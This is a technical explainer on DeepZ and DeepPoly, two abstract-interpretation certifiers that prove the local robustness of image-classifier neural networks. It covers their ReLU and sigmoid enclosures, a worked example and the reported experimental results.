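# DeepZ and DeepPoly: robustness certifiers for neural networks from Martin Vechev's group

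## What does it mean to certify a neural network, and what was missing in 2018?

DeepZ and DeepPoly are programs that prove robustness properties of neural networks. Given a trained image classifier, an image and a limit on how far each pixel may change, each program tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label. Both come from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly at the programming languages conference POPL.

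The second venue reflects the authors' backgrounds. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of both papers and then a doctoral student, had worked with Markus Püschel and Vechev on program analysis, which means proving facts about software without running it. The other authors, Timon Gehr and Matthew Mirman (DeepZ only), had led the group's first verifier for neural networks, *AI2* (2018), which they and their colleagues presented a few months before DeepZ. Singh is now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Vechev's SRI Lab works on reliable, secure and trustworthy machine learning. It now works mostly on large language models but still lists robustness certification among its subjects.

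### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Vehicle's tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* credits Christian Szegedy and co-authors with making the problem famous in 2013. In one example from the AI2 paper, an undefended network labels a handwritten 0 as a 9 after an attack adds a faint noise pattern to the image. The weakness has persisted through a decade of work on it. Marzari (2026), in a doctoral thesis on verification, still counts it as a significant risk in safety-critical uses.

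Local robustness is the property that a network gives one label to every input in a stated region around a given input. The usual region is the L∞ ball of radius ε, which holds all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. Write N(x′)ⱼ for the score that the network gives class j on input x′, and t for the label of the original image x. The network is robust on the ball if

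N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ⱼ for every other class j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i.

This property concerns only one image at a time. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier that gives every image the same label always satisfies it. Researchers therefore test many images and report verified robustness, the share of tested properties that a verifier proves, and they read it alongside the network's ordinary accuracy.

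Nobody can establish even this modest property by testing every image in the region. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, the region would hold 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Gehr and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which brightening 84 pixels of one digit, with intensities stored as 64-bit numbers, allows more than 10^1154 images.

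A cleverer kind of test, called an attack, searches the region for a misclassified image, typically by following the network's gradients. Attacks are good at finding failures, but when one finds nothing, the property may still be false. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) make this point about all such searches. Certifying a network on a region means proving the inequality above for every image in the region.

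### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. A complete verifier also, given enough time, answers every query with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one may answer "unknown" for a true property.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. Everything else in a simple network is a weighted sum plus a constant, called an affine operation. Each ReLU whose input may have either sign gives a solver two cases to consider, so the number of combinations can double with every such neuron. Robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all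 instances.

Two complete approaches were in use in 2017 and 2018. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classical procedure for linear optimisation, to handle ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming represents the two cases of each ReLU by a yes-or-no variable and uses an optimisation solver for the search. Robohub quotes Tjeng, the lead author of a paper on the mixed-integer method, as saying that if such a search finds nothing, no misclassified version of the image exists. These searches scale poorly to larger networks. In the AI2 experiments, Reluplex worked well on networks of up to about 600 neurons but often ran out of time on larger ones.

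The incomplete methods were faster but could fail to give an answer. Verifiers that used duality replaced the search for the worst image with a related optimisation problem, any solution of which gave a valid bound on how bad that image could be. Fast-Lin propagated linear bounds through the network layer by layer, but it accepted only fully connected ReLU networks, not the convolutional ones common in vision.

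Some certifiers also did not account for rounding error. A bound that is correct on paper can be slightly wrong once a computer rounds the numbers. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues note that both Reluplex and Fast-Lin are unsound for floating-point arithmetic, which networks use.

### Intervals on a small network

DeepZ and DeepPoly are incomplete certifiers. Both use abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs. The analysis starts with a shape that contains the whole input region and passes that shape through the network once, rather than running the network on one image after another.

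An abstract domain is the family of shapes that the analysis may use. An abstract transformer is the rule that takes a shape containing an operation's inputs and computes a shape for its outputs. The transformer is sound if the output shape contains every value the operation can produce from points in the input shape. If every transformer is sound, the final shape contains every possible output of the network, so any property that holds throughout that shape holds for the network. The final shape usually also contains points that the network cannot output, and if one of them violates the property, the proof fails even if the network satisfies it.

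The simplest domain, called the interval or box domain, stores a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. A small network from the DeepPoly paper shows how it works and where it fails. The input is an imaginary image with two pixels, x1 and x2, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. The network has two outputs, x11 and x12, and the property to prove is that x11 is always greater than x12. Singh works out the intervals in the lecture slides *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*. The last column below gives the values that the neurons can actually take.

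| Neuron | Computation | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | max(0, x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | max(0, x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | max(0, x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | max(0, x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
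| x12 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The interval for the difference reaches down to −1, so the analysis cannot prove the property. Yet the difference is never below 1.

The bounds first lose precision at x7. It could reach its upper bound of 4 only if x5 and x6 both equaled 2, which is impossible because x5 is 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and x6 is 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1. This error is harmless here because it raises only the upper end of the result.

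Interval arithmetic loses precision in the final subtraction. Both outputs contain x10, so it cancels and leaves x9 + 1, which is at least 1. Interval arithmetic does not track this shared term. It subtracts the highest value of x12, which requires x10 to be 2, from the lowest value of x11, which requires x10 to be 0.

Tighter intervals would not be enough to prove this property. With DeepPoly's sharper range for x11, [1, 5.5], plain subtraction still gives [−1, 5.5]. Even the exact ranges in the last column, [1, 5] and [0, 2], give [−1, 5]. Separate ranges can't be tighter than the exact ones, so the analysis has to track how the neurons depend on one another.

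### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set in which each variable is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols. A noise symbol is an unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty, and different variables can share it. With η₁, η₂ and so on for the noise symbols, each variable has the form

x = a₀ + a₁η₁ + a₂η₂ + … + aₚηₚ.

The range of an affine form is its centre a₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients. An L∞ ball can be written exactly in this form, with each pixel's original value as the centre and a separate noise symbol with coefficient ε for each pixel.

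In the small network, x1 = η₁ and x2 = η₂. The first layer then gives x3 = η₁ + η₂ and x4 = η₁ − η₂. Each has the range [−2, 2], as before, but the two expressions now share the symbols η₁ and η₂. Adding them gives 2η₁, which has the correct range [−2, 2], whereas interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4].

The box for the pair (x3, x4) is a square with corners such as (2, 2), which would require x1 to be 2. The zonotope is the diamond inside that square, with half its area, and it contains exactly the possible pairs.

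This holds for every affine layer. A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so the analysis only has to add up coefficients and loses no precision. The troublesome subtraction at the end of the network also becomes simple. The analysis computes x11 − x12 as (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, so the expression for x10 cancels, whatever it is, and x9 + 1 remains.

Zonotopes cannot exactly represent the bend in a ReLU. They are symmetric about their centre, and setting a zonotope's negative values to zero generally leaves an asymmetric shape. Any zonotope method therefore needs a rule for enclosing that shape in a new zonotope, and the quality of the whole analysis depends on that rule.

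### AI2 and its ReLU rule

AI2 scaled abstract interpretation to networks of realistic size, with up to 53,000 neurons. Gehr and colleagues wrote each layer as a combination of affine operations and case distinctions, so they could use any existing abstract domain that supports a few standard operations. AI2 was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks.

The experiments also showed how much the choice of domain matters. One test used 60 robustness properties of a fully connected MNIST network with 1,800 neurons. The properties covered ten images whose bright pixels could become brighter. Intervals proved 11 of the properties and zonotopes proved 43. Reluplex, given an hour for each property, proved none but found counterexamples to some. General polyhedra, which can express any set of linear constraints, are more precise than zonotopes, but they took several days even on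 the smallest networks.

AI2 handled the ReLU with a generic method from program analysis. It splits the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is at least zero and a part where it is negative. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the neuron to zero in the second. Then it merges the two with an operation called a join, which computes one zonotope that contains both.

Both the split and the join can add impossible points, because neither the pieces of a zonotope nor the union of two zonotopes need be a zonotope. An example in the AI2 paper makes the loss visible. There a neuron has the input

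0.5η₁ + η₂ − 0.5η₃,

which ranges over [−2, 2]. To enclose the non-negative part, AI2 keeps the expression and restricts η₂ to [0, 1]. The part that it has set to zero happens to lie inside this enclosure already, so the join changes nothing, and the restricted expression becomes the neuron's output. Its range is [−1, 2]. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but after this step the analysis can no longer prove even that.

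The method is also slow because it processes a layer one neuron at a time, and each split and join acts on the zonotope for the whole layer. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues blame the join for both the slowness and the imprecision of AI2. AI2 could recover some precision by keeping several zonotopes instead of merging them immediately, but running time grew with the number of zonotopes, and on the 1,800-neuron network, using up to 64 of them raised the number of proved properties only from 43 to 45.

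AI2 also had no rule for sigmoid and tanh, the smooth S-shaped activation functions that many networks used instead of ReLU. DeepZ kept the zonotopes but replaced the split and join with a direct formula that changes only one neuron's expression. It also added corresponding formulas for sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly then replaced the zonotope with a new domain of linear bounds.

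## How do DeepZ and DeepPoly enclose ReLU, sigmoid and tanh?

DeepZ and DeepPoly represent affine layers exactly, so apart from rounding, they lose precision only at the activation functions. Given a range [l, u] for a neuron's input x, both methods use straight lines to enclose the graph of the output y over that range. Both choose lines that enclose a small area, but only DeepZ requires them to be parallel.

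### DeepZ

If a ReLU's input range contains no negative numbers, its output equals its input, and if the range contains no positive numbers, its output is zero. A zonotope represents both cases exactly, so DeepZ has to approximate the ReLU only at unstable neurons, where the input's lower bound l is negative and its upper bound u is positive.

For such a neuron, DeepZ writes the output as y = λx + c + dη, where η is a new noise symbol. For a given x, y can lie anywhere between λx + c − d and λx + c + d. These values form a band of slope λ and vertical width 2d, which is a parallelogram of area 2d(u − l) between x = l and x = u. The vertically narrowest band that contains the ReLU graph therefore has the smallest area.

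To find it, subtract λx from the ReLU. For a slope between 0 and 1, the difference max(0, x) − λx is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 0. It is highest at one end of the range, where it equals −λl on the left or (1 − λ)u on the right. The band must be as wide as the larger of these two values. Raising λ increases −λl and reduces (1 − λ)u, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l). Slopes below 0 or above 1 give wider bands. The width at the best slope is −ul/(u − l), and the DeepZ rule is

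y = λx + μ + μη, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The lower edge of the band passes through the origin, and the upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u). Multiplying its vertical width by u − l gives an area of −ul.

In the AI2 example, the neuron's input 0.5η₁ + η₂ − 0.5η₃ ranges over [−2, 2]. For DeepZ, λ and μ are then both ½, so the output is 0.25η₁ + 0.5η₂ − 0.25η₃ + 0.5 + 0.5η₄. Its range is [−1, 2], no better than under AI2, but DeepZ leaves every other neuron's expression unchanged. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of the area at one neuron. They rejected this because it would take too much computation. It would also have prevented DeepZ from treating neurons separately.

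Sigmoid and tanh need a different argument because their graphs are curved everywhere. Write f for either function. Both are steepest at zero and flatten out on either side, so over any range [l, u] the slope is smallest at one of the two ends. DeepZ uses that smallest slope, λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), for two parallel lines:

y = f(l) + λ(x − l) below the curve, and y = f(u) + λ(x − u) above it.

The lower line starts on the curve at the left end and never rises faster than the curve, so it cannot cross it. The same reasoning applies to the upper line, followed leftwards from the right end. A steeper line could cross the curve, and a flatter pair would enclose more area. In zonotope form the rule is y = λx + μ₁ + μ₂η, where

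μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

The DeepZ paper omits the outer brackets in its formula for the half-width μ₂, so the ½ applies only to f(u). This must be a misprint. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the correct half-width is about 0.171, but the printed formula gives about −0.099. A band that narrow would miss both ends of the curve, and the verifier would be unsound.

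### DeepPoly

DeepPoly does not use noise symbols. It describes each variable by two linear bounds and a numeric interval:

Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

Here Lᵢ and Uᵢ are weighted sums of earlier variables plus a constant, while lᵢ and uᵢ are numbers. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepPoly relates neurons to other neurons, while DeepZ relates them through shared symbolic variables. DeepPoly uses at most 2n linear bounds for a network with n variables, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many.

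For an affine operation both linear bounds are simply the operation itself. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u), which is also the upper edge of DeepZ's band:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any line y = λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU. DeepPoly considers only the two extremes, y = 0 and y = x, and picks the one that forms the smaller triangle with the upper line. The triangle's area is ½u(u − l) for y = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for y = x, so DeepPoly uses y = 0 when u ≤ −l and y = x otherwise. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still offers this rule as one of two ways to choose the lower line.

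If DeepPoly chooses the line x, it must record l as the lowest value of the output, even though a ReLU never goes below zero. Singh and colleagues require the numeric interval to contain every value that the linear bounds allow, and the line x allows values down to l. This is a disadvantage in the example below.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines. Keeping both would give a smaller triangle, which Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, describes as the best convex enclosure of a single ReLU, but the number of bounds would multiply from layer to layer. For example, if x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≥ x3, and also x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4, then the sum x7 = x5 + x6 has four lower bounds: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In general, a sum with p positively weighted terms of this kind has 2^p lower bounds, which is about 10^30 at p = 100.

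If the input range straddles zero, DeepPoly bounds sigmoid and tanh with the same two lines as DeepZ. If the range lies on one side of zero, DeepPoly can replace one of these lines with a tighter one. To the right of zero, the curve bends downwards, so it lies above its chord, the straight line between its end points. DeepPoly uses the chord as the lower bound and keeps DeepZ's upper line. To the left of zero, the curve lies below its chord, so DeepPoly uses the chord as the upper bound and keeps DeepZ's lower line.

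DeepPoly also handles max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several neurons. If one input always exceeds the others, the output equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower limit as the output's lower bound, and the highest upper limit of any input as its upper bound.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly still needs numeric ranges, both to identify unstable neurons and to check the final property. To compute them, it replaces the neurons in an affine expression with their linear bounds, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain, and then inserts the inputs' ranges. Inserting the previous layer's ranges directly would also be sound, but it would lose the dependencies between neurons, as interval analysis does.

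The sign of each coefficient determines which bound to use. To find a lower bound on

v + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

To compute a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces xⱼ by its lower bound Lⱼ if its coefficient wⱼ is positive and by its upper bound Uⱼ if wⱼ is negative. This is sound because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For an upper bound, the two choices swap. After each replacement, DeepPoly adds up the coefficients of each variable, which can cancel shared terms.

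Once DeepPoly has chosen its lines, this procedure loses no further precision. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Fastened CROWN* for CROWN, a closely related method that uses the same kind of substitution. They compared its bounds with those from a linear program, which finds the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. If each activation has one line on each side, and the same lines are used for every bound, substitution gives the same bounds as the linear program. DeepPoly meets both conditions, so a slower linear programming solver could improve its bounds only by using different lines.

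### Which enclosure is smaller?

For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ's parallelogram has area −ul and DeepPoly's triangle has area ½·min(u, −l)·(u − l). If m is the smaller and M the larger of u and −l, these areas are mM and ½m(m + M). Since m is at most M, DeepPoly's area is never larger, and the two are equal only when the range is symmetric about zero. The triangle with both lower lines has area −ul/2, half of DeepZ's.

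| Input range | Both lower lines | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| [−0.1, 3.9] | 0.195 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

DeepPoly improves most on DeepZ when the neuron's input range lies mostly on one side of zero. In the last row, the neuron is almost always active, so using x alone as the lower bound is nearly as tight as using both 0 and x.

For the sigmoid on [1, 3], DeepZ's region has an area of about 0.262 and DeepPoly's about 0.131. DeepZ's region is a parallelogram. DeepPoly replaces one of its two parallel sloped lines with the chord, which leaves a triangle with half the area. When the input range includes both negative and positive values, the two methods use the same lines, so the areas are equal.

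Neither enclosure has the smallest possible area on [1, 3]. The band between the chord and the tangent parallel to it has an area of only about 0.078, and a zonotope could represent it. But the tangent reaches 0.992 at x = 3, where the sigmoid is only 0.953. Singh and colleagues considered only enclosures whose outputs stay within [f(l), f(u)], which excludes this band, so DeepZ's sigmoid rule is optimal only under that restriction.

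### The example network

Interval analysis could not prove that x11 − x12 is positive in the small network. DeepZ starts with x3 = η₁ + η₂ and x4 = η₁ − η₂, both with range [−2, 2]. Its ReLU rule, with λ and μ both ½, gives

x5 = ½η₁ + ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₃ and x6 = ½η₁ − ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₄.

Adding them gives x7 = η₁ + 1 + ½η₃ + ½η₄, with range [−1, 3]. The true x7 is never negative, but DeepZ has to treat the next ReLU as unstable. With l = −1 and u = 3, λ is ¾ and μ is ⅜, so

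x9 = 9/8 + ¾η₁ + ⅜η₃ + ⅜η₄ + ⅜η₅,

which ranges over [−0.75, 3]. Since x11 − x12 is x9 + 1, DeepZ bounds the difference by [0.25, 4] and proves the property.

DeepPoly faces a tie at x5 and x6, since both candidate triangles have area 4 on the range [−2, 2]. Singh and colleagues break it in favour of the lower line 0, which gives

0 ≤ x5 ≤ ½x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ ½x4 + 1.

The lower bound on x7 = x5 + x6 is then 0. For the upper bound, substitution gives ½x3 + ½x4 + 2. Replacing x3 by x1 + x2 and x4 by x1 − x2 turns this into x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Because x7 is never negative, DeepPoly can set x9 = x7 exactly.

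For x11 − x12, the first substitution again gives x9 + 1, which equals x5 + x6 + 1. This is at least 1 and at most x1 + 3, so the resulting interval is [1, 4].

| Quantity | DeepZ | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
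| x11 − x12 | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

DeepPoly's advantage here comes from its choice of lower line, not from back-substitution. With DeepZ's lower lines, ½x at x5 and x6 and ¾x at x9, back-substitution would also give a lower bound of 0.25. Fast-Lin uses this combination of DeepZ's parallel lines and back-substitution, and Singh and colleagues note in the DeepPoly paper that Fast-Lin has the same precision as DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks.

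### When the smallest area gives a worse bound

The area rule would have been equally satisfied with the other lower line at x5 and x6. Suppose DeepPoly had broken the tie that way, so that x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4. The lower bound on x7 becomes x3 + x4 = 2x1, which can be as low as −2, while the upper bound is still 3. The ReLU at x9 is now unstable. Its two candidate triangles have area 7.5 for the line 0 and 5 for the line x, so the rule chooses x9 ≥ x7. The difference x11 − x12 then satisfies only

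x9 + 1 ≥ x7 + 1 ≥ 2x1 + 1 ≥ −1,

and the proof fails. The larger triangle would have saved it, because x9 ≥ 0 immediately gives x9 + 1 ≥ 1. The same failure occurs if only one of the two ties goes the other way.

The failure does not depend on a tie either. Adding 0.01 to both x3 and x4 makes each range over [−1.99, 2.01]. The line x now gives the strictly smaller triangle at x5 and x6, so DeepPoly must use it under the area rule. DeepPoly's lower bound on the difference becomes −0.98, although the true difference is still at least 1. DeepZ's lower bound stays at about 0.25, so DeepZ proves the property on this altered network and DeepPoly does not. DeepPoly's smaller area at a single neuron with a given range therefore does not guarantee a better result for the whole network.

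The reason is that the area gives every point of the enclosure equal weight, while the final bound depends on the few points where the worst case lies. In the example, this is x1 = −1, where the true value of x7 is zero. The line 0 is exact there, but the line x is at its farthest from the graph. A rule based only on the range of one neuron cannot account for how later layers will use its output.

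The same thing happens with smooth activations. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a small network with two sigmoid neurons, each with input range [−2, 2]. When they enclosed each sigmoid between the lines that minimise the area, the bounds on the difference between the network's outputs were [−0.079, 6.073], which did not prove the property. Tangents at the two ends of the range gave [0.177, 5.817], which did. DeepZ and DeepPoly use these same tangents when the range is symmetric, as it is here. The tangents enclose about six times the area of the minimum-area lines, but they cap each neuron's output at its true maximum of 0.881, whereas the minimum-area lines allow values up to 0.935.

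Zhang and colleagues conclude that tightness at individual neurons is neither sufficient nor necessary for a tight result. In their example, choosing the lines to tighten the final output range narrowed it further, to [0.307, 5.693]. But for a network with several hidden layers, finding the best lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem that no known method solves both exactly and efficiently. DeepPoly's area rule needs only l and u, and later verifiers improved on it by adjusting the slopes step by step.

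## How much more could they prove, and at what cost?

Singh and colleagues tested both systems in 2018 and 2019 on the first 100 test images of MNIST and the first 100 of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For DeepPoly they counted only the images that the network classified correctly, so one percentage point in the results is about one image. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units, the neurons between the input and the output.

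Some of the networks had also been trained normally, some on adversarial examples found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, and some with DiffAI. DiffAI, a method from Vechev's group, computes zonotope bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve them, so it trains a network for the kind of analysis that DeepZ later performs.

### DeepZ

On the smallest MNIST network, with 610 hidden units, DeepZ proved the same number of properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower than both and proved far fewer. On the largest network, a convolutional one with 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at a radius of ε = 0.1, a tenth of the full range of pixel brightness, taking 133 seconds on average.

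The 97% was due in large part to DiffAI, which had trained that network. On an undefended network with only 1,810 hidden units, DeepZ proved 46% at a radius ten times smaller. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that networks trained to be verifiable are much easier to verify than others. Another asked Singh and colleagues to run attacks as well, since a low score can mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier is imprecise. The published paper does not include that comparison.

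### DeepPoly against DeepZ

The DeepPoly paper compares the two systems on the same networks. The first three networks in the table are fully connected and the others are convolutional. All but the last are MNIST networks.

| Network | Training | ε | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly time | DeepZ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNNMed (ReLU) | ordinary | 0.01 | 69% | 46% | – | – |
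| FFNNSigmoid | PGD | 0.03 | 80% | 23% | ≤ 15 s | ≤ 35 s |
| FFNNTanh | PGD | 0.015 | 94% | 1% | ≤ 15 s | ≤ 35 s |
| ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 78% | 79% | 61 s | 7 s |
| ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 43% | 37% | 88 s | 17 s |
| ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 400 s | 133 s |
| ConvBig (CIFAR10) | DiffAI | 0.008 | 40% | 33% | 331 s | 46 s |

The largest differences are on the sigmoid and tanh networks. DeepPoly and DeepZ use the same lines when a neuron's input range straddles zero, so DeepPoly's advantage must start at neurons whose range lies entirely on one side of zero. Tighter bounds there give narrower ranges in the next layer, and the gain can build up over six layers. Something similar happens with ReLU, where Singh and colleagues counted fewer unstable neurons under DeepPoly than under DeepZ on both networks where they measured this.

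The DeepPoly paper also says that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors on the paper's benchmarks. The paper's table contradicts this for ConvBig at ε = 0.2, although by only about one image. DeepZ also did slightly better on a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network for ε up to 0.1, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly proved 70%. Such reversals are possible because a smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee a better final bound.

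### Where the time goes

DeepZ's running time depends on the number of noise symbols. Each unstable ReLU adds one, and every later expression may have to include it. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, so DeepZ's time on the MNIST ConvBig network rises from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3. Sigmoid and tanh neurons add a symbol whenever their input can vary at all, so the time on those networks hardly changes with ε.

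Back-substitution takes up most of DeepPoly's running time. Suppose each layer has at most n neurons. An expression over one layer has up to n terms, and replacing all of them with bounds over the previous layer takes up to n² multiplications. Repeating this through L layers takes on the order of n²L multiplications for one neuron, n³L for a whole layer, and n³L² for the whole network.

DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, by up to 4 times on FFNNMed and up to 7 times on a CIFAR10 network. DeepZ starts with a noise symbol for every input value (3,072 for a CIFAR10 image) and carries these symbols through every layer, while DeepPoly's expressions reach the pixels only at the end of each substitution. This may explain part of the difference in speed.

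The order reverses on convolutional networks. A convolutional neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer, so most of its coefficients are zero. Singh and colleagues found that zonotopes exploit this sparsity better than DeepPoly's bounds do.

DeepPoly can also trade precision for speed. It can stop the substitution at any layer and use the numeric ranges already stored there, or substitute fully only for selected neurons. In the small example network, stopping at x5 and x6 would give x7 an upper bound of 4 instead of 3.

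### Rotations

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotation with interpolation, which they believed no one had done before. Interpolation computes each pixel of the rotated image as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. The set of all rotated images is curved, so a single box that contains it also contains many images that are not rotations of the original.

They therefore split the range of angles, from −45 to 65 degrees, into 220 batches of half a degree, and split each batch into 300 smaller intervals. The test image was a handwritten 3. For each small interval, they used interval analysis on the rotation program itself to bound each pixel. They then put one box around the 300 results in each batch and ran DeepPoly on the 220 boxes. All 220 proofs succeeded, in about eight minutes altogether. The attempt failed with one batch, even with 10,000 subdivisions,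 and with 220 batches that were not subdivided.

This proof covers every angle in the range, but only for one image and the smallest network in the study, so it doesn't show how often such proofs succeed. It also allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.001 before the rotation. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the original was the only 8-bit image in the region before rotation.

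### The gap between proofs and attacks

A later benchmark includes the attack results that the DeepZ reviewer wanted. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two CIFAR10 residual networks, which have shortcut connections that add a layer's input to a later output. Both were trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the share of test images that the networks classified correctly under a PGD attack and the share that plain CROWN bounds, which are mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's, could verify.

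| Network | ReLUs | ε | Withstood attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% |
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% |

On the deeper network at ε = 2/255, the plain bounds were practically useless. Each layer's approximations widen the ranges for the next, so the bounds become looser as depth and ε increase.

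The competition used 72 images that had withstood the attack (48 for ResNet-2B at 2/255 and 24 for ResNet-4B at 1/255). At the rates in the table, plain bounds would prove about 32 of them robust. The best competitor, which combined optimised bounds with branch and bound, proved 58, so much of the gap between the two percentages came from loose bounds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines at each neuron can close only part of this gap. DeepZ and DeepPoly both replace each activation function separately with a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle with both lower lines. The best bound any method of this kind can reach comes from a linear program that includes this triangle for every neuron and uses neuron ranges computed by similar programs.

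In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) called this limit a barrier and proved that it also applies to the verifiers based on duality. To find out how much it matters, they solved the linear programs exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1. The last row uses a fast method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, whose ReLU relaxation is equivalent to DeepZ's.

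| Share of test images | Trained on adversarial examples | Trained to be certifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Withstood a PGD attack | 84.14% | 86.61% |
| Proved by mixed-integer solver, one-hour limit | 65.63% | 85.55% |
| Proved by the best convex relaxation | 38.41% | 82.76% |
| Proved by the fast method | 28.66% | 81.68% |

For the first network, the optimal relaxation proved about 10 points more than the fast method, and the exact solver proved another 27. No choice of lines in DeepPoly could recover those 27 points. For the second network, all the methods proved nearly the same amount, because its training had made the relaxation accurate.

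Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius each method could certify, on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks without certifiable training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

A verifier can get past the barrier by bounding several neurons jointly or by splitting the query into cases. The barrier also doesn't apply to semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that takes more computation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a method that gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It encloses the ReLU together with the weighted sum that produces its input, rather than enclosing the ReLU alone as a function of that input. This uses information about the sum's individual terms that the triangle discards. A fast algorithm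 based on this method proved more than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

### Training with tighter bounds

Vechev's group found that training with tighter bounds can reduce the number of images on which a network is certified. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations and measured the percentage of images they could certify at ε = 0.3. Training with plain intervals gave 86.8%, with DeepPoly 70.2% and with DeepZ 69.8%. In the earlier DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues had predicted that tighter bounds would produce better networks, and suggested using their transformers in DiffAI.

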